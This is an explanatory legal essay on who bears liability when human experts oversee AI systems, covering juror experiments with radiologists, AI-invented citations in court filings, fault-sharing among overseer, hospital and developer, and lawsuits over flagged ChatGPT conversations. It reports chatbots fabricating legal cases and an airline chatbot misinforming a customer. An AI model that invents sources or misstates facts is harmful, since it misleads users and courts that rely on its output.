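Judges often settle each step separately and then treat it as certain, which ignores how doubts accumulate. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is more accurate, but the whole award then depends on whether the expert's chance of preventing the injury was 49% or 51%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. Awarding damages in proportion to the lost chance avoids that threshold and suits oversight, because a second look is meant to reduce risk. The objection is that some people would have to pay for injuries they probably did not cause, and the judges in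 *Gregg* worried about the cost of allowing such claims throughout medicine.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, will make causation easier to prove in some claims against developers. As Htin explains, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove how an AI system caused the harm, the court must presume the link unless the developer rebuts it. The victim still has to show that the link is likely. The presumption does not apply to negligence claims against a radiologist or an auditor, so a patient who cannot prove what a careful check would have changed may do better to sue the developer.

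## How jurors and courts have judged professionals who missed AI errors

A patient who sues a radiologist must persuade a judge or, in the United States, usually a jury. Most malpractice claims settle, and few of those involving AI have reached a verdict. Researchers have therefore studied jurors indirectly, by giving members of the public a short invented case and asking whether the doctor was at fault.

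### A chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an early experiment of this kind, conducted in March 2020. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which a hospital's AI system advises a doctor on the dose of a drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Of the 2,060 Americans who finished the study, 1,356 passed the comprehension checks and were included in the analysis.

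*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German hospital doctors. It included doctors because German judges appoint medical experts and rely heavily on them, whereas American jurors have to choose between experts hired by each side. Participants gave higher ratings to decisions they thought more reasonable.

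| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans in 2020 were clearly kinder to doctors who missed an AI error and followed its advice than to doctors who rejected correct advice, by an average of about 1.2 points. In 2023 the gap was only 0.4 points, and when the AI recommended the unusual dose, there was no significant difference between following and rejecting it. The two surveys worded the question slightly differently, which may explain part of the drop.

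The German doctors were more lenient than either group of lay people, rating the decisions about 0.7 points higher than the American adults did. An earlier survey by Khullar and colleagues found a similar difference, with 66% of the American public saying doctors should be responsible for errors in care delivered with AI, compared with 57% of doctors. An overseer might therefore be judged more leniently if people who know her job decide what was reasonable.

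### Radiologists who agree or disagree with the program

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that tested something much closer to oversight than the chemotherapy doctor's choice of treatment. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists whose patients were suing them. One had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, delaying treatment until it was too late. Some participants read that no AI was involved, some that an AI program had also missed the abnormality, and others that the program had found it.

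Some participants also learned the program's *false omission rate*, the share of scans it marks clear that contain an abnormality. 2 Minute Medicine (2025), a medical news service, reports these percentages of participants who sided with the patient.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it, with its false omission rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
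| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist in the hospital example agreed with a program that had wrongly flagged nothing, so the second and third rows apply to her. In the experiment, the program's miss did not significantly affect how participants judged the radiologists. Participants judged them more favorably after learning how often the program was wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and are more sympathetic to radiologists once they know it makes mistakes.

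A patient's lawyer could instead use the same statistic to argue that, if the hospital had told the radiologist that the program wrongly cleared one scan in 200, she had reason to look carefully for herself. The experiment did not include this argument.

The radiologists in the fourth row made a different mistake by overruling a program that was right. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought he had breached the duty of care if he had read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53% if he had also read it before seeing the program's result. Reading first may therefore protect radiologists in court as well as reducing automation bias. According to AJMC (2026), a journal on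 managed care, nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI has also missed the abnormality, as in the hospital example.

Jurors may also want to blame the AI program, which the law does not allow. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 Americans stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping call and a dangerous weight-loss plan. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. About 36% assigned some of it to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. Part of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. None of the users was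 a professional overseer, but the result suggests that jurors could shift some of the blame they would otherwise give an AI system to a person close to it.

### Little evidence about expertise itself

These experiments varied the AI's advice, the doctor's response or the people judging, but not the doctor's skill. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which some participants are told that an AI overseer is a leading specialist and others that she is newly qualified, to compare how much they blame her for missing the same failure.

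Research on related questions is mixed. Gilbert describes psychological studies in which participants judged people more responsible for causing a bad outcome if they should have known it might happen, even though they had acted just as people with no reason to know had. If jurors reason this way about experts, expertise could affect their view of causation as well as breach, although the law treats the two separately. But jurors might trust an expert's judgement and assume that anything she missed was hard to see.

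In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith measured the expertise of the people assigning blame. Participants who said they knew more about AI blamed the AI system more after a failure. Those who expected automation to be perfect also blamed the AI more, and blamed the human analyst less. A lawyer could use these findings when choosing jurors, but they are little help in predicting how jurors will judge an expert client.

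A useful experiment would keep the scan, the AI's output and the reading time the same, and change only the radiologist's experience. It should also tell participants how often radiologists with similar experience miss such an abnormality. Otherwise, they might blame an experienced radiologist more only because they assume experienced radiologists almost never miss anything.

### Whether a doctor must defer to a more accurate program

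When a program that finds more tumours than most radiologists flags a scan and a radiologist overrules it, she may be relying on her expertise or may merely be overconfident.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that failing to defer to a more accurate program is not in itself negligent in English law. The legal test is whether the doctor made a reasonable decision about a particular patient, and the program's average accuracy is little help in judging that. The program may do badly on patients of a kind that was rare in its training data. It may also be more accurate than the average doctor but less accurate than the doctor in question, and developers rarely publish the figures needed to tell.

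An invented example shows how much the second point matters. Suppose the program classifies 90% of scans correctly, an average radiologist 85% and a specialist 95%, and suppose their errors are independent. Over 1,000 scans, the average radiologist and the program disagree about 220. The radiologist is right about 85 of these and the program about 135, so the radiologist would do better to defer. The specialist and the program disagree about 140, and the specialist is right about 95 of them. With *d* for the doctor's accuracy and *a* for the program's, the doctor's chance of being right in a disagreement is

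*d*(1 − *a*) ÷ (*d*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *d*)).

This gives 39% for the average radiologist and 68% for the specialist. The specialist's record would help her explain why she trusted her own reading here, though it could count against her when she misses a tumour. Fewer doctors will be able to use this defence as programs improve. Berz cites research in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of doctors on written cases, so at most 15% of doctors would be able to use it.

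Berz accepts that doctors may sometimes need a good reason for rejecting a program's advice, but only when using the program on that patient is lawful and clinically appropriate. A body such as NICE, which issues guidance on treatments for England's health service, should also have endorsed the program, and the doctor must be able to understand, in medical terms, why it gave that answer. She could then justify rejecting the advice by showing, for example, that the patient differed from those the program was designed for, but a vague unease about AI would not be enough.

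The last condition is debatable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because clinical trials have shown that the drugs are effective. If equally good trials showed that a program saved lives, it would be odd to excuse a doctor for ignoring it just because it gave no explanation for its output. Berz replies that drugs have met clear standards of safety and effectiveness, and that current testing of medical AI gives doctors no such assurance. This is a reason to wait for better testing, and it would weaken if testing improved.

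Physicians Practice (2026) reports a stronger challenge from an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, which argues that when AI alone consistently beats humans alone, asking doctors to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. In the research Berz cites, however, groups combining people and AI did better than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. Whether a doctor should overrule a better program therefore depends on whether she can recognise when she is right and it is wrong.

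According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers think AI could place "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians", who have to know when to override a system without knowing how it reaches its answers. In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Patil adds that doctors risk blame whether they wrongly follow a system or wrongly override it, though they have no control over which systems their hospital buys.

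Mock jurors were harsh on radiologists who rejected a correct AI warning, but no harsher on those who missed something the AI also missed than on those who had no AI. A radiologist worried about being sued is therefore safer agreeing with the AI, even when she has good reason to think it is wrong.

A juror might also forget how many of the AI's warnings are false. Berz describes a breast cancer test that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 9% of those with a positive result do. A doctor who dismissed every positive result would usually be right, but only patients whose cancer she missed would sue, and the jury would hear about just one of them.

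Dismissing a warning without follow-up could still be careless, because a 9% chance of cancer easily justifies another test under the Hand formula. A radiologist who disagrees with the program can still ask a colleague to look or order another scan. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, warns that follow-up also causes patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everyone pays for the tests. Whatever the radiologist decides, a written reason will help her later. Berz recommends recording how a doctor accepted, changed or rejected the AI's output, and Clyde & Co gives similar advice to doctors who consult chatbots.

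### Invented cases in court documents

Courts have judged hundreds of cases in which experts or lay people filed documents without checking them, citing court decisions that a chatbot had invented or misdescribed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects these rulings in an online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. By June 2026 it contained about 1,600 examples from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States and 59 from Britain, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

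Vaquill AI, a legal software company, counted 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October 2026, of which 587 involved lawyers. Almost all the others, close to 890, involved people representing themselves. Legal training has not stopped lawyers from making the error, but the counts don't show that lay people make it more often per document, since the database depends on courts noticing errors and readers reporting them.

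The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A very junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against his council. One judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court later concluded that she had either used AI to draft the document, which she denied, or cited fake cases deliberately. It decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so inexperienced and appeared to have been working beyond her competence, but referred her to her regulator. Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* (2026) notes the court's warning that lawyers who neglect their duties in this way risk serious sanctions.

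In the same judgment, the court dealt with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which the client had done the legal research with AI tools and his solicitor put it in court documents without checking it. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The client had made the original error, but the court thought it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research, and it referred the solicitor to his regulator. The solicitor was in effect the overseer, and he had that role because of his legal training.

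A taxpayer without a lawyer made much the same mistake in *Harber v HMRC* (2023), citing nine invented decisions in an appeal against a tax penalty. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were false or how to check them. It explained at length why fake cases waste time and damage trust in the courts, but did not punish her for citing them.

In *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), the taxpayer represented himself at the First-tier Tribunal hearing, but ICAS's *AI at the tax tribunal* explains that a firm of chartered accountants had prepared his written argument. According to the law firm CMS, the argument cited five cases that were irrelevant and wrongly or misleadingly summarised. Elden said he had contributed nothing to the document and had relied entirely on his accountants. The tax information service Ross Martin reports that the accountants would neither confirm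 nor deny using AI until they had seen the draft judgment. They then admitted it and blamed editing mistakes made under "acute time pressure". The judge criticised the accountants, refused the tax authority's request to throw out Elden's appeal, and imposed stricter requirements for checking documents.

Ross Martin reports that in another recent tax case, the tribunal said it was understandable that someone without a lawyer might turn to AI, but that everyone must make sure their submissions are true. It did not refer the person for contempt.

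In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to both lawyers and people representing themselves. Anyone who signs a court document certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". According to the official notes, the standard is the same for people without lawyers, but judges can take their situation into account. The majority took much the same approach to the Wisconsin truck driver, counting expertise as one of the circumstances.

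In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on six invented cases. One lawyer had about 30 years' experience but said he had not realised ChatGPT could make cases up. The judge faulted them most for standing by the cases after the court and their opponents had questioned them. Penalties have since become heavier. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge who thought fines were not deterring lawyers publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, though only one had used ChatGPT. The other two had put their names to the documents without checking the citations.

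Judges often only warn people without lawyers, as in a 2024 Hawaii case that Charlotin records, but some have ordered large payments. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man who represented himself to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal costs, twice the fine in *Mata*. Nearly all the cases he cited were fictitious, and his appeal broke several other rules. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found at least 24 financial penalties against people without lawyers in Charlotin's database, the largest more than $66,000. Charlotin told Bloomberg that invented citations were often one of several reasons for a penalty, and that many of these people also brought vexatious claims.

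Money is part of the case for leniency. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford Law School, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that people who cannot afford a lawyer will naturally depend on free or cheap AI tools. They may also find it harder to check the results. Anyone can search for a case name and find that the case does not exist. But checking whether a chatbot has misrepresented a real case requires reading and understanding it, which is easier with legal training. A lay person therefore has a better excuse for errors like those in Elden's documents than for invented cases like those in *Harber*, although accountants made the errors in Elden's documents and a lay person submitted the invented cases.

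All these penalties enforce duties to the court. Lawyers must not mislead judges, and anyone who signs an American court document vouches for it. A judge can punish a false citation that harmed nobody and did not affect the result, whereas a claimant in negligence has to prove a loss. People's behavior after the error is discovered also affects a sanction much more than it would a negligence claim. England's *wasted costs order*, which cost the barrister in *Ayinde* £2,000, comes closest to negligence. Judges can make one when a lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has wasted money, but not against people representing themselves.

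The sanctions decisions are better evidence for treating trained and untrained people differently than for judging each professional by her own ability. Judges expected lawyers to check citations because they were lawyers. In *Ayinde*, the barrister's inexperience did not excuse the fake cases, but it helped her avoid contempt proceedings. The lawyer in *Mata*, who had thirty years' experience, could not rely on his ignorance of ChatGPT, and nothing in the decision suggests that a newly qualified lawyer could have.

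## How a loss is divided among overseer, employer and developer, and who answers for an AI monitor

A patient whose tumour was missed would rarely sue the radiologist alone. The hospital and the developer have more money, and they may have been careless too. If a court finds several parties at fault, it must decide how much each pays and who bears the shortfall if one of them can't pay. The rules for dividing the loss can affect an overseer's finances more than the standard of care does.

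### When the employer pays

Vicarious liability makes an employer compensate people whom its employees negligently injure in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Judges usually justify this on the grounds that the employer profits from the work, directs it and can insure against its risks. If the radiologist carelessly missed the tumour, the hospital owes the patient full damages. The hospital may also be negligent in its own right, perhaps because it gave the radiologist too many scans to read.

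The radiologist is also personally liable, and in theory the hospital could recover the damages from her. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked with him. The employer's insurers paid the father and then recovered the money from the son. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

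Vicarious liability usually doesn't cover independent contractors. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays Bank was not vicariously liable for sexual assaults that a doctor allegedly committed while examining its job applicants, because he was in business for himself. A freelance red-teamer is probably in the same position. Many American radiologists are too, because they work for independent practices, although some courts hold a hospital liable if it let patients believe that the doctor was its employee. An overseer's personal liability may depend more on her contract than on her skill. If the best-known specialists are the most likely to work for themselves, they will be the most exposed to liability.

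### A $1 million loss

Under *several liability*, each party at fault pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the injured person can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and a party that pays more than its share can then claim *contribution* from the others. English courts normally apply joint and several liability, and under a 1978 statute they set contributions that are "just and equitable". Some American states keep joint and several liability, some have largely abolished it, and others apply it only to parties above a certain share of fault or to certain kinds of loss.

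Suppose a missed tumour causes a loss of $1 million, and a court puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the hospital and 20% on the reviewer. In the table, a bankrupt developer has no insurance and pays nothing.

| | Patient receives | Developer pays | Hospital pays | Self-employed reviewer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone solvent, either rule | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
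| Developer bankrupt, several liability | $500,000 | Nothing | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer bankrupt, joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | Nothing | $600,000 | $400,000 |

When everyone is solvent, each party ends up paying the same amount under either rule. Under joint and several liability, the patient might collect the full $1 million from the hospital, which would then have to recover $500,000 from the developer and $200,000 from the reviewer.

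The rules differ once the developer is bankrupt. Courts that spread a missing share usually do so in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. If *f* is a solvent party's share and *b* is the bankrupt party's, the solvent party ends up paying

*f* ÷ (1 − *b*)

of the loss. The reviewer's 20% becomes 40%, which seems harsh. But the patient wasn't at fault at all, and several liability would leave her half a million dollars short.

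If the hospital employs the reviewer, it also pays her share, for a total of $500,000 in the first two rows and the full $1 million in the last.

Expertise can affect how fault is divided. The official notes to the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law that only a few American states have followed, list a person's superior or inferior capacities among the factors for comparing fault. Suppose a jury decides that the reviewer's expertise makes her miss less excusable, and moves ten percentage points of fault from the hospital to her. A self-employed reviewer would pay $300,000 instead of $200,000, or $600,000 instead of $400,000 if the developer is bankrupt and liability is joint and several. If the hospital employed her, its total bill wouldn't change.

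A jury also risks counting expertise twice if it finds the reviewer negligent only because an expert should have seen the tumour, then gives her a larger share of the loss for the same reason. The larger share could be fair if she knew about the program's weakness and ignored it. The argument for it is much weaker if she was merely capable of doing better, because the developer could have fixed the program for every patient, while she could protect only those whose scans she read.

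Contracts can override all these figures. Tschider (2024) notes in *Humans Outside the Loop* that AI developers use liability limits and indemnities to shift losses to others. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer for any claim, it could have to pay the developer's 50% even though the developer was solvent.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over the system. She calls that person a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light seemed to show that a valve had closed, but it indicated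 only that the valve had received a signal to close. Many people blamed the operators, who had acted on this misleading information.

The idea fits some of what happened after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over when necessary, was looking down. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her.

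The board also criticised Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, stopped sending a second operator on test runs, and rarely checked whether its operators were paying attention.

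Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Uber had already settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no court divided the fault between Vasquez and Uber.

Vasquez was the only person prosecuted, although Uber's choices had made a crash more likely. She had no control over the software, but she could have watched the road, and the board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to brake.

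A jury divided the fault for a Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

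In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It assessed compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages (Reuters, 2025). McGee had already settled with the claimants and was not a defendant. Florida has largely replaced joint and several liability with several liability, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share of about $86 million. Under joint and several liability, the claimants could have sought that from Tesla too, less any credit for his settlement.

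The claimants argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and admitted he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes blaming the driver as Tesla's usual strategy. That strategy had worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking.

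Trial judge Beth Bloom rejected a challenge to the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla, lists the company's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive award to three times compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

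In both cases an individual took most of the blame, but Uber settled with members of the victim's family, and a jury ordered Tesla to pay damages, a verdict Tesla is appealing. The moral crumple zone therefore seems to describe blame better than compensation. It would describe compensation well if the overseer were also the person hurt, because in most states a driver who was 67% at fault for his own injuries would have recovered nothing, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

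Tschider worries that a developer may put a person "in the loop" partly so that it can blame human error when someone sues. A court can resist this by asking how much judgement the person really exercised. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) distinguishes a tool that assists a decision from one that in practice makes it. In its example, an insurer calls its claims software advisory but gives staff heavy caseloads and makes them justify in writing any departure from the software's advice. If a patient is treated too late as a result, the insurer is responsible for having set up the work that way. This reasoning should help an expert overseer, since her skill matters little if her employer has made it hard to use.

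### Who answers for an AI monitor

Nobody can sue an AI monitor, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

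Vicarious liability in its usual form doesn't cover an AI monitor either, because it requires a wrong by an employee or someone similar. A claimant has to show that a product was defective or that a person or company was careless. In English law, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers adequate for AI harms, the claim would fall under the ordinary rules of negligence.

In the hospital example, the monitor raised no alert because the fall in positive findings was smaller than the threshold the hospital's engineers had set. If the engineers chose that threshold without estimating how many tumours could be missed without triggering an alert, they may have been negligent, and the hospital would answer for them. If they followed instructions from the monitor's developer, more of the fault would lie with the developer.

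If the monitor had raised an alert and a manager had closed it unread, the patient would have a much stronger case against the hospital, which could no longer argue that it had no warning. The manager might have a fair excuse if the monitor produced 200 alerts a day and nearly all were false. But those facts would count against whoever chose such a noisy monitor or gave one manager all the alerts to read.

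Courts have dealt with similar problems before. Colorado Lawyer describes Colossus, a program that many American insurers adopted in the late 1990s and early 2000s to value injury claims. Insurers said their staff were free to depart from its figures, but lawsuits and regulators' investigations showed that it put considerable pressure on settlements. Courts and regulators treated its output as part of the insurer's own conduct.

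### European rules for defective AI

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to hold a monitor's developer responsible because it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It also helps some victims prove causation. The developer is strictly liable for defects but has some defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states can restrict that defence.

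A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose under the directive. One example is a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire, and an AI monitor that misses a dangerous drift is similar. The developer could reply that no monitor catches everything and that it had told buyers which failures its monitor would miss.

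Under Article 13 of the directive, a developer also owes the victim the same amount when someone else's act or omission, such as an overseer's carelessness, contributed to the damage. The injured person's own fault can still reduce the award. The developer of the hospital's program would owe the patient the full $1 million, and would then have to seek contribution from the hospital under national law. With a similar rule in Florida, Tesla would have owed all $129 million of the compensatory damages.

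A hospital can become the manufacturer if it builds a monitor for its own use, or substantially modifies one outside the original developer's control. Changing an alert threshold within the range the developer allows probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, but retraining the monitor on the hospital's own scans might. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Someone who lost only a job offer because a monitor failed to detect a biased hiring program could not claim under it.

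The withdrawn AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and would sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. A claimant could have used that presumption against a hospital that failed to monitor a system according to its instructions.

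But the proposal would have done little about careless human reviewers, because its preamble excluded damage that followed from a person's own assessment when the AI system had only given information or advice. A patient could therefore have used it more easily against a hospital that relied on an AI monitor than against one that relied on a radiologist. The Commission has withdrawn the proposal, so both claims now depend on each country's ordinary negligence law.

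### Whether a better monitor raises its operator's duty

Operators may have to use a good monitor once one is available, even if their competitors don't. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another decision by Judge Learned Hand. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the American east coast in March 1928. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios then, although sets were cheap and reliable. Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

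The same argument appears in the dispute over the Tesla verdict. In the *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the Chamber and other business groups object that the features the claimants wanted were "not industry custom" in 2019. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, custom is relevant but not decisive. Tesla's better argument is that one of the features did not yet exist. It says no car in the world could then brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. That argument is weaker for the other two features, because since 2017 Cadillac had been selling a car that monitored drivers by camera and restricted where they could use its hands-free system.

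Once an operator has a monitor, what reasonable care requires depends on how accurate the monitor is. Suppose a human check of one output costs $20 and catching a failure prevents $5,000 of harm on average.

| | Older monitor | Better monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs that are wrong | 2% | 50% |
| Expected harm prevented by checking a flagged output | $100 | $2,500 |
| Unflagged outputs that are wrong | 1% | 0.1% |
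| Expected harm prevented by checking an unflagged output | $50 | $5 |

With the older monitor, the Hand formula requires a human to check every output. With the better one, it requires checks only of flagged outputs, because a $20 check of an unflagged output prevents just $5 of harm. But the operator must be willing to spend much more to check each flag. If the only person available to check a flagged output overnight were a specialist who charges $400, the formula would require the operator to call her for the better monitor's flags but not for the older one's.

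A better monitor therefore reduces the duty to search and increases the duty to respond. The duty to search shrinks only if the operator has good evidence of what the monitor misses. That evidence may be hard to get for frontier AI, because many of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening.

Operators might react by avoiding monitors, because a company without a monitor has no flags to ignore. American internet law has dealt with this problem. In 1991 a New York court held the online service CompuServe not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had not reviewed. Four years later another New York court, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, treated a rival service as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened them with software and human moderators. Congress reversed that result in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects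 services that moderate in good faith.

Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company can be negligent for failing to use a monitor, which reduces the incentive to avoid monitors. The rule works less well against a company that can plausibly say no adequate monitor existed, so a regulation requiring monitoring would be more reliable.

### Lawsuits over ignored flags

Several claimants now argue that OpenAI's systems or staff noticed danger and the company did too little about it. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, the complaint alleged that the company's monitoring had repeatedly flagged his messages and that no meaningful intervention followed. Fortune (2025) reported that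 OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages as self-harm content.

The complaint's argument resembles the one about the tugs' radios. As quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, it alleges that OpenAI could "identify and stop dangerous conversations" and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If that is true, the company did not need to buy or invent anything new.

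Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) brings claims in both strict product liability and negligence. According to TIME (2025), the family's lawyers said the amended version accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct, where the original alleged reckless indifference. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. No court appears to have ruled on whether the flags required OpenAI to do more.

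The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, involve human overseers as well as an AI monitor. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the school, and then herself. OpenAI has acknowledged that it had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and that she had opened another one. The company said it had considered alerting the police but did not (Associated Press, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting them.

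Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes seven lawsuits from April and 30 from September. According to the complaints, OpenAI's investigators reviewed the flagged conversations, found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. The September complaints also allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role in it. No court has made findings on any of this.

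The claimants would also have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who had never used its product. The nearest Californian precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which a patient killed a young woman after telling his therapist that he intended to. California's Supreme Court held that once a therapist has concluded, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, he must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI could reply that its users are not patients and that no particular victim was identifiable. The claimants could answer that the company had hired specialists to recognise such threats. Van Rootselaar's crime would not necessarily excuse OpenAI, since a foreseeable crime by a third party doesn't automatically break the chain of causation.

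If the claimants are right, the expert overseers did their job by recognising the threat and reporting it to people with the authority to act. Because a warning from trained investigators is harder to dismiss than one from an automated filter, their expertise would then be a reason to hold the company more responsible, not a reason to hold them responsible.

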